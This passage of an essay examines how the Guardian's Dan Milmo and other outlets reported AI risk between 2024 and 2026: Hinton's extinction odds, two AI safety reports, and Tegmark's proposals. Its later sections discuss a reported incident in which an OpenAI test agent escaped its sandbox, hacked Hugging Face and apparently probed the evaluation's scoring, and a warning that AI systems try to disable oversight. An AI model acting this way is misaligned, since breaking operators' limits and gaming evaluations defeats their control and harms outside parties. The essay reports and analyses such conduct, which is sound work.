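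There is a fair case for the headline. Hinton's earlier estimate was 10 per cent, and his new one was 10 to 20 per cent. He accepted Javid's remark, though weakly, and said AI was developing much faster than he had expected, which is a good reason to raise an estimate. Milmo also wrote that the earlier figure was for a "catastrophic outcome", whereas the new one was for extinction. Extinction is one kind of catastrophe, so someone who gives catastrophe a 10 per cent chance can give extinction 10 per cent at most. If Hinton meant both terms strictly, his estimate for extinction had either stayed at 10 per cent or risen.

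Hinton may not have meant the figures so strictly. In May 2024 Fast Company Middle East had described his 10 per cent as the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, which is the same event over a period ten years shorter. If the risk is equal in every year, a 10 per cent chance over 20 years becomes 1 − 0.9^1.5 over 30 years, or about 15 per cent, the middle of his new range. He could have kept the same view of the danger and given a higher number because the question covered a longer period. He was offering a rough judgement, so the arithmetic can't show what he was thinking, but it does show that the two figures are poor evidence of a change in his view.

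Milmo's version overstates what Hinton said. The best evidence is Hinton's answer to the direct question, "Not really". People say "if anything" when they accept that a change would be in a certain direction, without quite agreeing that there has been one. A headline giving his odds as 10 to 20 per cent would have been accurate and almost as alarming, but it would have sounded less like news. To his credit, Milmo printed the exchange in full, so anyone who read a few paragraphs further could see the overstatement.

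Macao News' *AI's 'godfather' thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years has become more* (2024) appeared three days after Milmo's article and opened with a very similar sentence.

| Version | Had Hinton changed his estimate? | Figure | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radio exchange, as Milmo quoted it | "Not really", then "If anything" | 10% to 20% | The same one in ten risk the programme had asked about |
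| Milmo's headline and opening | He had "shortened" the odds | 10% to 20% | Extinction within 30 years |
| Macao News | He had "upped" his prediction | "As much as" 20% | Humanity wiped out; later, a "catastrophe" |

Macao News left out "Not really" and Javid's prompt, and gave only the upper limit of the range. It then described a one in five chance of catastrophe within three decades, though catastrophe is a much broader outcome than extinction. Together, these small changes turned a hesitant answer into a firm prediction that the danger had doubled.

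The rest of Milmo's story follows the pattern of his 2023 warnings. Hinton blamed the profit motive and wanted governments to make big companies do more safety research. LeCun appears only in the last paragraph, where Milmo reported that he had played down the existential threat and thought AI could save humanity from extinction. As in the liability story, Milmo gave LeCun's conclusion but not his reasons. Macao News did not mention LeCun. Milmo mentioned misuse by "bad actors" but not bias or job losses, although he had written a separate story about jobs in January.

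## 2025 and 2026: from summit warnings to reported incidents

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) came out on 29 January 2025, a month after Milmo's story about Hinton's odds. The government had commissioned Bengio to lead the report after the Bletchley Park summit, and it brings together existing research on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. A second edition followed in February 2026. Milmo wrote an explainer on each edition, so readers can compare how he handled much the same material a year apart.

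### Two safety reports

*What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* (Milmo, 2025) covers six subjects from the first edition of the International AI Safety report, and *‘Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions’* (Milmo, 2026) covers seven from the second. The table lists them in the order Milmo gives them.

| Place | January 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
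| 1 | Jobs | Improving capabilities |
| 2 | Environment | Deepfakes |
| 3 | Loss of control | Safeguards against biological and chemical weapons |
| 4 | Bioweapons | AI companions |
| 5 | Cybersecurity | Cyber-attacks |
| 6 | Deepfakes | AI that undermines oversight |
| 7 | | Jobs |

The first report's account of risks begins with malicious uses such as deepfakes and reaches jobs only after loss of control, so the newspaper chose to open with jobs. Its article's passage on jobs is also about twice as long as the one on loss of control. In it, Milmo cites a Tony Blair Institute estimate that AI could displace up to 3 million private-sector jobs in the UK, though the institute expected new roles to keep the eventual rise in unemployment to the low hundreds of thousands.

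Ranking the environment second is harder to justify on the explainer's figures. Data centres and data transmission accounted for about 1 per cent of energy-related greenhouse gas emissions, and AI for up to 28 per cent of data centres' energy use. Multiplying the two gives AI roughly 0.3 per cent of those emissions at most. The growth in emissions is a better reason for concern. In July 2026 Milmo reported that the combined emissions of Microsoft, Amazon and Google had risen 19 per cent, mainly because they were building so many data centres, and had reached about a third of France's.

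In his 2026 explainer, Milmo moved jobs down to last place and dropped the environment, so these two subjects did not steadily displace loss of control in his explainers. Studies in Denmark and the US had found no effect on total employment, but a UK study had found slower hiring at companies highly exposed to AI, especially for junior roles. The first report has a section on bias, but neither explainer has an entry on it.

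The 2026 headline highlighted two near-term subjects, deepfakes and AI companions. The Irish Examiner ran the same article under the headline *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, which mentions no particular danger.

In the passage on companions, Milmo reported that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users, about 490,000 people a week, showed signs consistent with an acute mental health crisis. He gave no headcount for the 0.15 per cent with a heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, which would be just over a million people on the same number of users. Giving a headcount only for the smaller group makes it look like the larger one. He also included the report's caution that there was no clear evidence that chatbots were causing mental health problems rather than being used more by people who already had them.

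Neither explainer contains much about remedies. Milmo noted that the second report described the current situation and did not recommend policies, but that it would probably "help frame the debate" at the next summit, in India. By contrast, all four of the autumn 2023 stories included a proposal, from a pause to labels for AI-made media.

### What became of the sceptics

In a January 2025 explainer, Milmo reported that expert opinion on loss of control varied "greatly". Some experts thought it implausible, some likely, and some fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The first view is roughly LeCun's, but Milmo doesn't name him or give his reasons.

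The February 2026 explainer doesn't mention that group. It reassures readers that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, cannot yet work alone for long enough to make loss of control a real prospect. Unlike the first explainer, it doesn't tell readers that experts disagree about whether loss of control could happen.

Bengio had given the same reassurance in January 2025, when he told Milmo that an AI unable to plan far ahead was hardly going to escape human control. The 2026 explainer also gave this limit as a reason why AI could not carry out a whole cyber-attack alone and had not yet caused more disruption at work. But it cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI could complete doubled every seven months. At that rate, that length would have more than tripled between the two explainers.

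LeCun gave different reasons in 2023. AI's progress on longer tasks might count against his claim that AI needed new conceptual breakthroughs, but it has little bearing on his claim that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Milmo omitted LeCun, and so gave readers a reassurance that was likely to become outdated soon.

The explainer already contained signs of this. Under a heading about AI not yet being able to carry out fully autonomous attacks, Milmo reported Anthropic's account that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool against 30 organisations in September 2025. A handful of the intrusions succeeded, and Anthropic said that 80 to 90 per cent of the operations had needed no human intervention.

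### Familiar people behind new documents

By the Paris summit of February 2025, governments had largely shifted their attention away from catastrophic risk. Dozens of countries signed a declaration calling for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" (DW, 2025), but the US and the UK declined. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. Britain, by contrast, objected that the text was vague about global governance and did not address national security enough.

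Campaigners and scientists gave most of the warnings in the stories that followed. Bengio chaired both safety reports. In January 2025 Milmo reported Bengio's concern that the progress of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, could increase safety risks. In December he reported Bengio's warning that AI systems were showing signs of self-preservation, such as trying to disable oversight. "Self-preservation" suggests a motive, though a system might also try to disable oversight simply because it obstructs a task. Hinton was less prominent, and the 2026 explainer mentions him once, as a senior adviser to the report.

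Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, were the source of three more stories in 2025. The first, The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), appeared on 10 May. The copy on the news archive News Sniffer has no byline, so it is better evidence of the newspaper's framing than of Milmo's. Tegmark said he had found a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He and three students proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of an all-powerful AI escaping human control. They named it after the physicist Arthur Compton, who had estimated the chance of the first nuclear test igniting the atmosphere.

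The comparison makes the figure sound more reliable than it is. Compton was dealing with a particular bomb and a known physical process, whereas Tegmark was estimating the behaviour of a system nobody has built. The story doesn't include his method for reaching 90 per cent or any near-term harms, and the only opposing voice is Vance, who had said in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The Guardian quoted Vance to set up Tegmark's reply that the gloom had lifted. As evidence, he cited a new list of research priorities, drawn up in Singapore by a group that included Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

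Tegmark had also changed his proposed remedy. He wanted a pause in September 2023, but in May 2025 he wanted companies to publish their odds first, hoping that an agreed figure would create the political will for international rules.

The second story, in July, covered the Future of Life Institute's grades for AI companies. In its summary, the *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025) credits some companies with "modest progress" but reports a striking lack of commitment in many areas, above all on the risk of losing control. Outside experts graded the companies from A+ to F. The grades are more informative than a single scientist's fears, because a company can answer a specific criticism of its procedures. They are still judgements, though, and a campaign group decided what to grade.

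In October the institute published a call to ban the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Prince Harry and Meghan Markle were among the signatories. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025), an Associated Press story that Fortune carried, named Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, in its headline. Milmo's story left him out. British readers may have cared more about the royal couple, but Bannon's name was the best evidence that the call had support from the American populist right as well as from scientists and celebrities.

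Most of the warnings in these stories therefore came from Bengio or from Tegmark and his institute, even when the headline came from a report or an index. That is partly because the stories are about AI risk, where both men would be expected to appear. It doesn't show how often either appeared in Milmo's other work.

In December 2025, Milmo reported on AI-made TikTok videos with 4.5 billion views, drawing on *Agentic AI Accounts*, an investigation by the European non-profit AI Forensics. The investigation found 354 accounts that posted almost nothing but AI-generated material. Together they had published more than 43,000 posts, which averaged about 100,000 views each. Some of the material sexualised women with childlike features, gave fake medical advice or was racist. The 4.5 billion figure includes views of harmless posts, so it measures the accounts' reach rather than the harm they did.

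### The Hugging Face break-in and the word "rogue"

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward the following week. OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity test in a closed environment, with some of the usual safeguards reduced, when its AI found a way onto the internet and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected the intrusion and stopped it.

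Milmo's story was headlined *AI agent went rogue and hacked startup by itself, OpenAI reveals*. In *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face*, a guide for the security company Bitdefender, Cluley (2026) put it first in a list of dramatic headlines and asked whether the incident was as serious as they suggested.

Unlike almost everything Milmo had written about loss of control, the story's main source was a company describing its own accident, so readers did not have to judge a forecast. In the story, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for mandatory independent testing, mandatory disclosure of incidents and international cooperation. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) also reported his demands and described him as one of the first lawmakers to respond.

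"OpenAI reveals" makes "rogue" sound like the company's own admission. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, also attributed the word to OpenAI, but the phrase quoted from the company was "unprecedented cyber incident". WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* quotes a description of the AI going to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". That wording describes excessive zeal, which is more comfortable for OpenAI than "rogue" because it implies that the system was at least trying to do its job.

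Milmo's headline was typical of the coverage and milder than some of it. In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, Newport collected other examples, including the Wall Street Journal's "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares" and an Associated Press joke about the director of *The Terminator*.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist and visiting professor at the University of Surrey, objected to this kind of language. "Was this really running amok? No," he told Scientific American. The magazine's own news report, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, had used both "went rogue" and "ran amok". In his view, the agent did what it was asked to do. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, replied that hacking another company was not an allowed way to do the task.

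Whether the agent went "rogue" depends on the definition. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* says agents may go rogue when they take actions their instructions did not explicitly set out. That is too broad, since people use agents to avoid spelling out every step. If the word means malice or rebellion, Woodward is right to reject it. A sensible middle definition is that the agent broke limits its operators had set, and the break-in clearly fits that.

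METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August. It found that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than by stealing the answers. OpenAI pointed to the investigation in its reply to questions from Congress, according to a follow-up letter from Rep. Greg Casar's office.

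This finding weakens Woodward's objection, because OpenAI had asked the agents to complete a cybersecurity test, not to investigate the marking. But an interest in the marking is not a sign of malice, or of a wish to escape human control for its own sake. Several agents were involved, so the singular "AI agent" also looks like an understatement, though Milmo could not have known that in July. "By itself" was accurate if it meant without human direction.

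The incident went only part of the way to loss of control, which requires that operators cannot stop the AI. OpenAI failed to contain its agents, but Hugging Face stopped the break-in. The incident did undercut the reassurance in Milmo's February explainer, which reported that AI could not carry out a cyber-attack from start to finish. Five months later, Hugging Face described an attack in which an AI agent had done so.

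In September the Guardian published a commentary, separate from Milmo's reporting, by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI. According to Common Dreams, they used METR's findings to challenge early reports that the agents had simply been trying to do well in a test. Common Dreams also reported a call for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies. The commentary gave Guardian readers a fuller account of why the agents acted as they did than the first news stories could.

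### The rest of the beat in summer 2026

A media database lists 22 stories by Milmo from June and July 2026. They are grouped below by main subject, which gives an idea of how much of his time AI risk took.

| Main subject | Stories | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Child safety and social media age limits | 9 | The UK's planned ban for under-16s; AI tools that turn ordinary photos into abuse images |
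| Business, regulation and the workplace | 5 | Apple's and Google's app stores; Anthropic's copyright settlement |
| Cybercrime and fraud | 4 | The Transport for London hackers; scam advertisements |
| Data centres | 2 | Carbon emissions; delayed and cancelled projects |
| Releases and failures of powerful AI models | 2 | The Hugging Face break-in; OpenAI's staggered release of GPT 5.6 |

Only the Hugging Face story is about loss of control. The GPT 5.6 story is related, since the US government had asked OpenAI to limit the model's release while officials worked out how to vet new models. Two of the child safety stories are about AI misuse that was already hurting people, and they quote watchdogs who reported a rising number of cases. Six others are about the under-16s ban, which the government announced in June, so a table covering a different two months might have looked quite different.

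None of the 22 stories is mainly about biased decisions by AI, jobs lost to it, or fears of an investment bubble, although the one on delayed data centres comes close to the last of these. In it, the Uptime Institute, which advises the industry, warned that many of the announced projects might never be finished.

The listing may be incomplete, and its summaries are much shorter than the articles. Its Hugging Face headline matches the one Cluley quoted. The listing ends in July, before METR published its findings, so it doesn't show whether Milmo used the word "rogue" again after more was known about what the agents had done.
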